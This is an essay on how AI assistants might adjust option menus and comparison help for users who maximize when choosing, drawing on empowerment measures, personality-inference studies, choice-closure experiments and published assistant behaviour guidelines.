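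In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They trained it to complete only the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long.

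So an assistant trained to increase people's influence offered them less. The researchers used the same cutoff for what counted as predictable for everyone, and picked one that people had tended to like in a pilot study. A cutoff like this could easily be adjusted to the person.

### How many options are best?

The usual measure of empowerment favours the longest possible menu, because it assumes that people can pick out any option without error. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that counts the goals a person can reliably attain. Let *C* be the probability that she attains a particular goal if she has it. Her power, in bits, is:

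*I* = log₂ (sum of *C*<sup>ζ</sup> over all her possible goals)

The number ζ (zeta), which must be greater than 1, sets how much reliability matters. If ζ is 2, being able to bring about either of two outcomes for certain is worth log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while having a 50% chance of each, whatever she does, is worth log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ at 2 mainly because this makes their measure of power symmetric. Someone who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs then has log₂ *k* bits of power, and someone who has to leave it to chance has −log₂ *k* bits.

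Now suppose an AI decides how many options, *k*, to show a person. Each option serves a different goal, and she gets what she picks without delay. Heitzig and Potham assume that she picks the option that serves her goal with probability:

*p* = *e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1)

The number β (beta) measures how reliably she picks what serves her goal. At β = 0 she picks at random, and the higher it is, the fewer mistakes she makes. Since she could attain each of the *k* goals with probability *p*, her power is:

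*I* = log₂ (*k* × *p*<sup>ζ</sup>) = log₂ *k* + ζβ log₂ *e* − ζ log₂ (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1)

An extra option increases the first term because it adds a goal she could attain. It also increases the last term, which counts against her, because there is one more option she could pick by mistake. Her power is greatest where the two effects are equal:

1/*k* = ζ / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1), so *k* = (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1) / (ζ − 1)

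With ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options for someone whose β is 2, and about 19 for someone whose β is 3. This table gives the power of each person, in bits, along with the usual measure of empowerment:

| Options | Usual measure | Power if β = 2 | Power if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| 11 | 3.46 | 0.99 | 2.29 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 0.65 | 2.40 |
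| 50 | 5.64 | −0.22 | 2.08 |

The "best" menu still leads to many mistakes. A person whose β is 2 picks the right option from six 60% of the time, and a person whose β is 3 picks the right one from 19 53% of the time. Setting ζ at 3 would halve the menu sizes and raise these figures to between 70% and 80%. The elegant symmetry argument for setting ζ at 2 doesn't take into account how many mistakes people are willing to accept.

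The table also suggests that making options easier to compare can help more than removing some. For someone whose β is 2, cutting the menu from 20 options to six adds 0.44 bits, while keeping all 20 and raising her β to 3 adds 1.75 bits. Heitzig and Potham note that β may depend on the situation, which would give the AI a reason to make choices clearer.

Their menu calculation also assumes that only one option will satisfy each person. Ben is happy with any phone that meets his standard. If two in five phones do, and β is 2, the same choice rule gives him an 83% chance of picking a good enough phone whether the shop stocks five or 50. Ana wants the one best phone, and her chance of picking it falls from 65% with five phones to 13% with 50. The AI therefore has much less reason to worry about menu length when it is helping a satisficer with a stable standard.

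### Accurate but unhappy

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could estimate β by observing people, which would already be a way of adjusting to the person. But β measures how accurately people choose and doesn't capture how they feel about choosing. An AI that relies on it could therefore give careful maximizers the longest menus, even though they may regret their choices the most. Suppose Ana reads every review and nearly always identifies the phone that suits her best. The AI will estimate that her β is high and show her a long menu. She may then spend a week on it and wonder for months whether she missed something.

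An AI that shows short menus to people who make mistakes would also show them to some maximizers, who might resent it. In Pittsburgh, maximizers did slightly worse on tests of decision skills, and in Los Angeles, maximizing scores did not predict who chose well among drug plans.

The measure could account for the time spent choosing, because Heitzig and Potham give a goal less weight the longer it takes to attain. In an earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an AI carries out an impatient person's order at once but asks a patient person to confirm it several times. But a discount for delay doesn't distinguish between someone who enjoys spending a week comparing phones and someone who dreads it.

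### The case for adjusting

The main argument for adjusting to the person rests on what Scanlon calls fully individualized value. If an AI is supposed to benefit Ana, it should go by what having 50 phones to choose from is worth to her. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance between autonomy and assistance may differ between individuals, age groups and cultures.

An AI has to show some number of options even if it doesn't adjust to the person, so designers who choose one menu length for everyone are still deciding whom it will suit. A menu of 20, for example, suits people whose β is about 3 but is too long for people whose β is 2.

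An AI can also adjust to a person without considering personality. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, designed an assistant that learns how large a change a user can evaluate. A programmer might reject a sweeping rewrite of her code because it would take too long to check, but accept a smaller improvement. In their model, the chance that she accepts a proposal depends on how much it would improve her code, minus a penalty that grows with how much it would change the code. The assistant estimates the penalty from her answers and plans later proposals accordingly. In simulations where checking proposals was the main difficulty, it did better than assistants that ignored the penalty.

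Learning this way may sometimes require an assistant to show Ana more than she can cope with, because the assistant often learns most about a person's limit from a proposal they will probably reject. In an illustrative example from Zhu, Katt and Kaski, the most informative proposal has only about a 17% chance of acceptance.

### What wrong guesses cost

Suppose half of an AI's users have a β of 2 and half have a β of 3. The best single menu for both groups has 11 options, which leaves each person only about 0.1 bits short of what a personal menu would give. But if the AI tries to adjust and mixes people up, it shows 20 options to someone who should have six, or the reverse, and that person ends up about 0.35 bits worse off than with 11. The AI therefore has to guess right about 77% of the time before adjusting does any good:

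0.345 / (0.345 + 0.105) ≈ 0.77

The figure would be lower if people differed more than this, because one menu would then suit them less well.

Language models have not inferred personality this accurately from conversation. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews with 555 adults who had filled in a short personality questionnaire. The highest correlation between a model's answers and a person's own was 0.27. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a correlation of that size would correctly sort people into above and below average about 59% of the time. One model gave very similar answers each time it ran, but this consistency was not evidence that the answers were right.

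Newer models may do better, and asking the right questions seems to help. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model guided the conversation, and its scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a questionnaire. That would sort people correctly about 62% to 70% of the time. Participants rated the conversation and the questionnaire as equally accurate, even though the two gave clearly different scores for some traits, so people may not notice when an AI misjudges them.

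Maximizing might be easier to detect from behavior than the broad traits, such as extraversion, that these studies measured. *Automated Detection of Decision-Making Style* reports good to high accuracy in predicting decision-making style from mouse movements. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) used a year of records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao to measure how much each customer maximized, and found that maximizers abandoned more purchases and regretted more of those they made. A shop with long records may therefore be able to identify people who compare a lot, at least in that shop. It would still have to find out whether they would be happier with fewer options.

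Even a perfect measure of maximizing would reveal little about how happy someone is, since the original correlation of −0.25 amounts to about 6% of shared variance. If an AI's guess had a correlation of 0.58 with the true maximizing score, and its errors had nothing to do with happiness, the guess would share only about 2% of its variance with happiness:

(0.58 × 0.25)² ≈ 0.02

Nor would this small correlation show that a shorter menu would help.

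### From a group average to a stereotype

An AI that cannot tell how someone feels about choosing may rely on what it knows about similar people. On average, older adults want about half as many options as students, so an assistant might show a 78-year-old a short list. But she could be a retired engineer who loves comparing 40 cameras.

Language models seem to rely on group averages when they have a user's profile. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 people had answered a survey about their values. Giving GPT-5.1 details such as a person's age, education and occupation raised the average correlation between its answers and the person's from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of people, the model's answers were closer than their own to the typical answers of their group. A random member of the same group would have been closer about 50%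 of the time.

This can happen without prejudice, because it makes sense to guess close to the average when there is so little information. But people who differ from their group then get an assistant that doesn't suit them.

Giving GPT-5.1 a simulated conversation with the person instead of a profile reduced the 81% to 32%, so the model relied less on the stereotype. However, the correlation with the person's own answers also fell, to 0.54 after a conversation about careers and 0.57 after one about investments, both lower than when the model knew nothing about the person.

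The AI may also make such adjustments without telling anyone. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may change its recommendations after a user mentions a Kwanzaa celebration or asks about playground games. Useful adjustment may also be hard to achieve without stereotyping. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which examined models that take speech as input, the models that stereotyped less also tended to personalize less. This pattern was clearer for gender than for age.

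### Is a fixed objective neutral?

One attraction of an empowerment objective is that the AI doesn't have to decide what makes a life go well. It increases what Ana can do and leaves her to decide what is worth doing. If the designers also tell it to reduce her regret, they have to decide how much regret matters. With a β of 3, Ana has 2.40 bits of power with 20 phones and 1.94 with six, so they would have to decide whether avoiding a week of worry is worth losing 0.46 bits. A hedonist would probably say that the worry matters and that the bits matter only for the pleasure they lead to. Someone who thinks autonomy is good in itself might keep the longer menu. The formula can't settle this because it doesn't specify how to weigh power against feelings.

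But leaving feelings out is not neutral either, since it treats Ana's regret as worth nothing in itself. An empowerment objective favors some theories of well-being over others, even though it is fairly neutral between goals such as wanting a camera or wanting a phone.

Heitzig and Potham's framework leaves room for a compromise. They define a goal as any condition of the world a person might want, which includes "having a good phone and not worrying about it." If the AI took goals like this into account, a long menu would lose some of its value for anyone likely to worry, and the designers would not have to rank peace of mind above everything else. But the AI would need to predict who will worry, so it would face the same problem of judging people correctly.

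User ratings are not a reliable guide to how an assistant should adjust, because people do not always like what gives them more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. An assistant that adjusted its menus to maximize Ana's approval might end up choosing for her.

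### Three designs

Designers could handle the differences between people in at least three ways:

| Design | Who or what sets the number of options | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | One formula with the same settings for everyone | It suits some people badly, and they cannot change it |
| Inferred trait | The AI's estimate of what the person is like | People may not notice when it is wrong |
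| User-set control | The person, who can bring back every option | People may not know what suits them |

A fixed objective is simple, applies to everyone equally and requires no personal data. If people differ only moderately in how accurately they choose, a medium-length menu leaves them only slightly worse off than a tailored one. But a fixed objective doesn't account for someone who chooses accurately but finds choosing miserable.

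A system can infer whether someone is a maximizer or a satisficer without any effort from the user. *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types* (2025) describes a system that does this and asks people it classes as maximizers more questions before recommending something than people it classes as satisficers. This could go wrong even if the system classes people correctly, because a maximizer may want a thorough search without wanting to answer more questions, especially now that an AI can do the comparing.

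**A user-set control** lets Ana decide how long the list is each time she chooses. The other phones stay one step away, so her empowerment is still 5.6 bits under the usual measure. A short list therefore doesn't have to conflict with expanding her options, and it should provoke little reactance.

The best arrangement is probably a control over the number of options, initially set to a moderate number. The AI could learn from Ana's mistakes how to make the options easier to compare, which helps her whatever her personality. If it suspects that she would prefer a shorter list, it can say so and let her decide, since a guess does much less harm when she can reject it than when she never hears about it.

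Ana should not have complete control when other people are affected. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated assistants that helped one person while another person was nearby. In 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, the bystander lost some control over what happened. A manager's assistant might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms to leave the manager's options open, leaving none for anyone else to book. Similarly, an assistant that held 30 apartment viewings for Ana because she likes to compare could take options away from everyone else looking for a home.

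A control for the number of options also relies on people knowing what is good for them. Maximizers have given up time to get larger option sets and then been less satisfied with what they chose, so Ana may well set hers to the maximum even if that leaves her less satisfied.

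## Should an AI go along with a user's maximizing or help reduce it?

An AI should usually go along with a user's wish for the best option, while helping her notice when more searching is unlikely to find a better one. It has much less reason to try to make her care less about having the best, because there is little evidence that any intervention reduces maximizing, or that maximizers would be happier if it did.

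Suppose Ana needs a new laptop. Over three weeks she has asked an AI assistant for 39 comparisons, and tonight she asks for a fortieth. The assistant could respond in three ways:

- **Keep searching.** It runs the comparison and says nothing about the other 39.
- **Help her stop.** It runs the comparison, but also helps her work out what would be enough for her to buy.
- **Encourage a different attitude.** It suggests that she would be happier if she cared less about having the best laptop.

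### Can anyone turn maximizing down?

Psychologists have had more success increasing maximizing than reducing it. In Ma and Roese's experiments, putting people in a maximizing mindset increased their regret only when they learned that they had missed the best option.

*The Impact of a Maximizing Mindset on Regret and the Omission Bias* (Schnieder, 2017) describes one of these experiments, in which people played a game called Best Deal. They chose five times among three offers on a product such as milk, with a lot of information and little time. After each choice, they saw which offer had been the best value. Players in the maximizing frame of mind found more of the best offers but also felt more regret, even after the researchers controlled for how many best offers each player had found.

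Schnieder ran a similar experiment with 152 adults and found no reliable effect on regret. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Schnieder asked both groups to choose the best deal, so the control group may have been maximizing too. With about 75 people per group, the experiment could also have missed an effect of nearly half a standard deviation.

Making people maximize for a few minutes is very different from getting someone to stop after years of it. Mindfulness exercises, which train people to attend calmly to the present moment, might help someone stop. Two experiments have looked at mindfulness and maximizing together, but both measured maximizing only before the exercise, so they cannot show whether the exercise reduced it.

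In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, Shortland, McGarry and colleagues (2021) had 398 Americans listen to either a breathing exercise or part of a Harry Potter audiobook, then make decisions in emergencies where every option was bad. The researchers conclude that mindfulness made people more willing to act, but made high maximizers more likely to avoid acting. Their figures give little support to either conclusion. Willingness to act averaged 6.25 out of 10 after the breathing exercise and 6.24 after the audiobook. The exercise's effect did differ for people with high scores on decision difficulty and on satisficing, but not reliably for those with high scores on alternative search, so the people it made more avoidant were not clearly maximizers.

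Duan, Nordin and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Action*, found a larger effect among 320 Chinese students. Those who heard a five-minute mindfulness recording chose to act in 72% of such emergencies, compared with 54% for those who heard a neutral one. The benefit was smaller for high maximizers. The session took about 20 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. In a master's thesis, Bos found that a short meditation did not change people's tendency to avoid regret.

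The assistant could still suggest a breathing exercise if Ana seems tense, but it has no grounds for telling her that the exercise will stop her from comparing laptops.

### Committing to a choice

Maximizers may be less satisfied partly because they don't fully commit to their choices. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, describes a study by Sparks and colleagues (2012) in which people rated posters, chose one and then rated them all again. Satisficers tended to raise their rating of their chosen poster and lower their ratings of the others, while maximizers' ratings changed less. Maximizers also highly valued being able to change their minds.

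This might suggest that Ana should buy a laptop she cannot return. Similarly, in earlier research, people who had to give up one of two photos liked the one they kept better if they could not swap it later.

Rebecca Shiner's research (2015) complicates that advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes her first experiment, in which students ranked nine art posters and could take home either their third or their fourth choice. Shiner told some that the choice was final and others that they could swap posters any time in the next month. Satisficers were more satisfied when the choice was final, but maximizers were when they could swap.

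Both studies could be right, because a chance to swap may relieve a maximizer at first but still keep her from settling. Shiner's students rated their satisfaction just after choosing, so we don't know from the experiment how they felt at the end of the month. In a follow-up, most students, especially maximizers, preferred to be able to swap, but some of the most extreme maximizers preferred a final decision as a way of coping with their anxiety. The assistant should therefore ask Ana which she would prefer rather than infer it from her being a maximizer.

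People can also treat a decision as finished whether or not they can reverse it. In *The Impact of Choice Closure on Satisfaction*, Gu (2013) calls this choice closure and finds that small physical acts can bring it about. Students chose one chocolate from a tray of either six or 24, and some put a transparent lid back over the rest before eating. With 24 chocolates, those who replaced the lid rated their satisfaction at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 4.78 for those who left it off. They also reported comparing their chocolate less with the others, although they could still see them. With six chocolates, the lid made no reliable difference.

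In an experiment with biscuits, students who closed the menu themselves after choosing were more satisfied than students who left it open (6.33 compared with 5.33). Closing the menu made no difference when the experimenter opened and closed it for them. Replacing a lid did not help if it happened before the choice or if the biscuit was picked at random. Gu, Botti and Faro (2013) published most of these experiments in *Turning the Page*.

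An assistant that declares Ana's search over may therefore not make her any more satisfied. It would do better to let her archive the comparisons herself once she has bought a laptop. This is a guess, though, because the experiments used snacks, did not separate maximizers from satisficers, and measured satisfaction within minutes.

Closure can also be a mistake. Gu, Botti and Faro (2018), in *Seeking and Avoiding Choice Closure to Enhance Outcome Satisfaction*, had 403 people choose one of 12 short animal videos. The researchers then told them that other viewers had rated it either below or above average. While watching, some saw a picture of all 12 videos with the labels "selected" and "not selected", which encouraged closure. These are their average ratings of satisfaction, out of 9:

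| What people heard about their video | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 7.65 | 6.91 |
| Above average | 6.85 | 7.46 |

Looking back at the alternatives is unpleasant after a bad choice but enjoyable after a good one, though people seem to expect the reverse. In a similar study of 104 students choosing chocolates, 75% of those who learned that they had chosen an inferior chocolate thought they would be more satisfied without the labels, compared with 31% of those who had chosen a superior one.

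If Ana buys a laptop, dislikes it and asks how it compares with the others, the answer may make her feel worse. If she can still return the laptop, the comparison may be worth the discomfort. If she can't, the assistant could point out that the answer won't change this purchase, then give it if she still wants it. She might want it to help her choose better next time. People in another of these studies expected that benefit, but the researchers did not test whether their second choices improved.

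The effect of the labels is also hard to reconcile with the biscuit experiment, because the labels affected satisfaction even though nobody in the video study did anything to close the choice. Perhaps a label works because it describes the person's own decision, which a menu closed by someone else does not. Designers will need to test both labels and menu closing in software before relying on either.

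### When searching costs almost nothing

AI makes maximizing more reasonable in one sense. Ana used to spend her own time examining each laptop, but an assistant can examine hundreds in a few minutes, so it is rational to hold out for a better one, as the stopping calculation implied.

But Ana still has to read what the assistant finds and decide what to do about it. Suppose each comparison brings in one new laptop, in random order, and takes her 15 minutes to read. The chance that the next one beats all 40 she has seen is 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. If she asks for another 40 comparisons, the chance that at least one of those laptops beats the first 40 is a full 50%, which may sound like a good reason to carry on. The size of the improvement matters as well. If laptops are worth between 0 and 1 to her, with every value equally likely, the best of 40 is worth 40/41 on average and the best of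 80 is worth 80/81:

80/81 − 40/41 ≈ 0.012

If the best laptop is worth $1,000 more to her than the worst, she can expect to gain about $12 from ten more hours of reading. The assistant could easily misjudge a laptop's value to her by more than that.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to search widely and report briefly. Misuraca and Fasolo (2017), in *Maximizing versus Satisficing in the Digital Age*, argue that people can now seek the best option without endless comparison, for instance by relying on experts or picking a destination's top-ranked hotel.

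How the assistant presents its results may matter too. Misuraca and Fasolo describe a 2012 experiment by Levav, Reinholtz and Lin in which people who moved from small sets of music to larger ones sampled more and took longer to decide. Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, found that people are less committed to a choice when they see the options one after another than all together. Forty separate comparisons come close to combining growing sets with one-at-a-time viewing. The assistant could instead show the three best laptops side by side, once.

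Research on choosing with AI has mostly measured whether people like the process. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either a search tool based on a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model finished faster, made fewer queries and were more satisfied with the experience. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Like Khodakov's thesis experiment, the study could not measure regret about a purchase, because participants did not buy anything.

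Ana might therefore enjoy all 40 comparisons and still be no happier with the laptop. She could also be happier with it because she trusts the search. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who use assistants for real purchases until well after the return period ends.

### What Ana asks for and what is good for her

One argument for serving Ana's stated aim is that the money and evenings she spends are her own. We don't expect a librarian to refuse a reader a fortieth book about trains. The assistant also knows very little about why Ana keeps asking. For example, she might be buying laptops for her whole office.

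This is difficult because Ana has more than one aim. She asked for another comparison, presumably because she wants a good laptop, and she may want it before her old one stops working. An assistant that attends only to her latest message could help her work against those aims.

Others think the assistant should serve **what Ana would endorse on reflection**. If she said in the first week that she wanted to decide by Sunday, and that Sunday was two weeks ago, the assistant takes her seriously by reminding her, because her considered plan is at least as much hers as tonight's request.

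When Ana has not stated a plan, the assistant has to guess what she would want on reflection, and it may attribute its designers' opinions about shopping to her, so asking her is safer. Even her considered view can rest on a mistake, as the research on closure illustrates, so the assistant should give her the relevant facts before it asks.

A third view is that the assistant should protect **Ana's well-being**, even if she would not ask it to. Three weeks of worry are bad for her whether or not she approves of worrying. A company that earns more when people use its assistant more has a reason to count her 40 requests as a success, so someone has to counter that incentive. In a review that Misuraca and Fasolo cite, Johnson and colleagues (2012) recommended focusing on satisficing as a tool for helping people choose.

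This argument is weaker because satisficing is not known to work as a treatment. Maximizers' lower average happiness does not establish that Ana is unhappy or that a few remarks from an assistant would help. If she is prone to reactance, those remarks might make her search longer. The case for speaking up is much better when the harm is plain, for example if she says she has stopped sleeping because she keeps checking prices. But the assistant would then be responding to her distress, and it would have the same reason to respond if she were a satisficer.

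### Correcting the means, changing the ends

The assistant can do a good deal for Ana without deciding what she should want. Telling her that the next laptop has a 1 in 41 chance of beating the rest helps her judge how well more searching would serve her goal. Persuading her that the best laptop is not worth wanting would change the goal itself. People who favour going along with her stated aim should welcome the first but have good reason to object to the second.

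Telling Ana how long she has spent choosing can also correct her sense of the time, since maximizers tend to underestimate it, according to a review by Misuraca and Fasolo. They also report that maximizers feel more time pressure than satisficers under the same limit, so a deadline Ana picks is probably better than a countdown the assistant imposes.

Another reason to leave Ana's goal alone is that regret is linked more to searching and difficulty deciding than to wanting the best. If those links are causal, Ana could keep her goal and avoid much of the regret by letting the assistant do the searching. But the experiments by Ma and Roese induced a frame of mind that combined wanting the best with comparing, so wanting the best may still hurt when a person learns that she missed it. After Ana has bought a laptop, the assistant should therefore not volunteer news of better deals or bad reviews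 unless she can still use it. In research by Kim and Miller, bad reviews had the worst effect on people who had struggled to choose.

The same advice can be about how to reach a goal or can change the goal, depending on what the person wants. "Write down what you need and buy the first laptop that has it" is advice about means if Ana wants a good laptop soon, but if she wants the best one, following it would mean giving up her goal. The assistant can make that change explicit by telling her what she would gain and lose.

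Ana may also say she is tired of being like this and ask for help. Encouraging a different attitude would then serve both her stated aim and her well-being. The assistant should still admit how little is known about what works. *A Theory of Mindful Decision-Making*, for example, proposes mindfulness and self-compassion as a remedy for the downsides of maximizing but does not test this.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

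OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. Both documents cover conflicts between what a user asks for and what is good for her, though neither contains a rule about comparison shopping.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to follow a user's instructions and address what they imply, within limits set by OpenAI and developers. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's best interests, but it should respect her final decision. It must not steer her to pursue its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission.

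Under these rules, the assistant should run the fortieth comparison. It may mention that the last ten changed nothing, but it should continue if Ana wants to. It should not quietly leave out a few good laptops to simplify her decision, even if that would make her happier.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes users' well-being part of helpfulness. Claude should consider a user's immediate request and deeper goals, respect their right to make decisions about their own life, and give weight to their long-term flourishing. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. The constitution describes enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, but also describes paternalism and moralizing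 as disrespectful.

Claude therefore has a more direct reason to raise the pattern itself. After the thirty-ninth comparison, it could ask Ana, as a friend might, whether comparing is still helping. The warning against moralizing means it shouldn't lecture her about settling for good enough. Anthropic's document gives more weight to what Ana would endorse on reflection, while OpenAI's gives more weight to what she says she wants. Both leave the decision to her and allow the assistant to help her stop, but not to change her attitude without her knowledge.

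The documents describe what the companies intend, but an assistant can fall short of them for ordinary reasons. If Ana starts a new conversation each evening and the assistant keeps no memory of the earlier ones, it will treat her fortieth request as her first. An assistant that remembers could give her the comparison, tell her that the same laptop has ranked first since her twelfth request, and ask what she would need to see to buy it.
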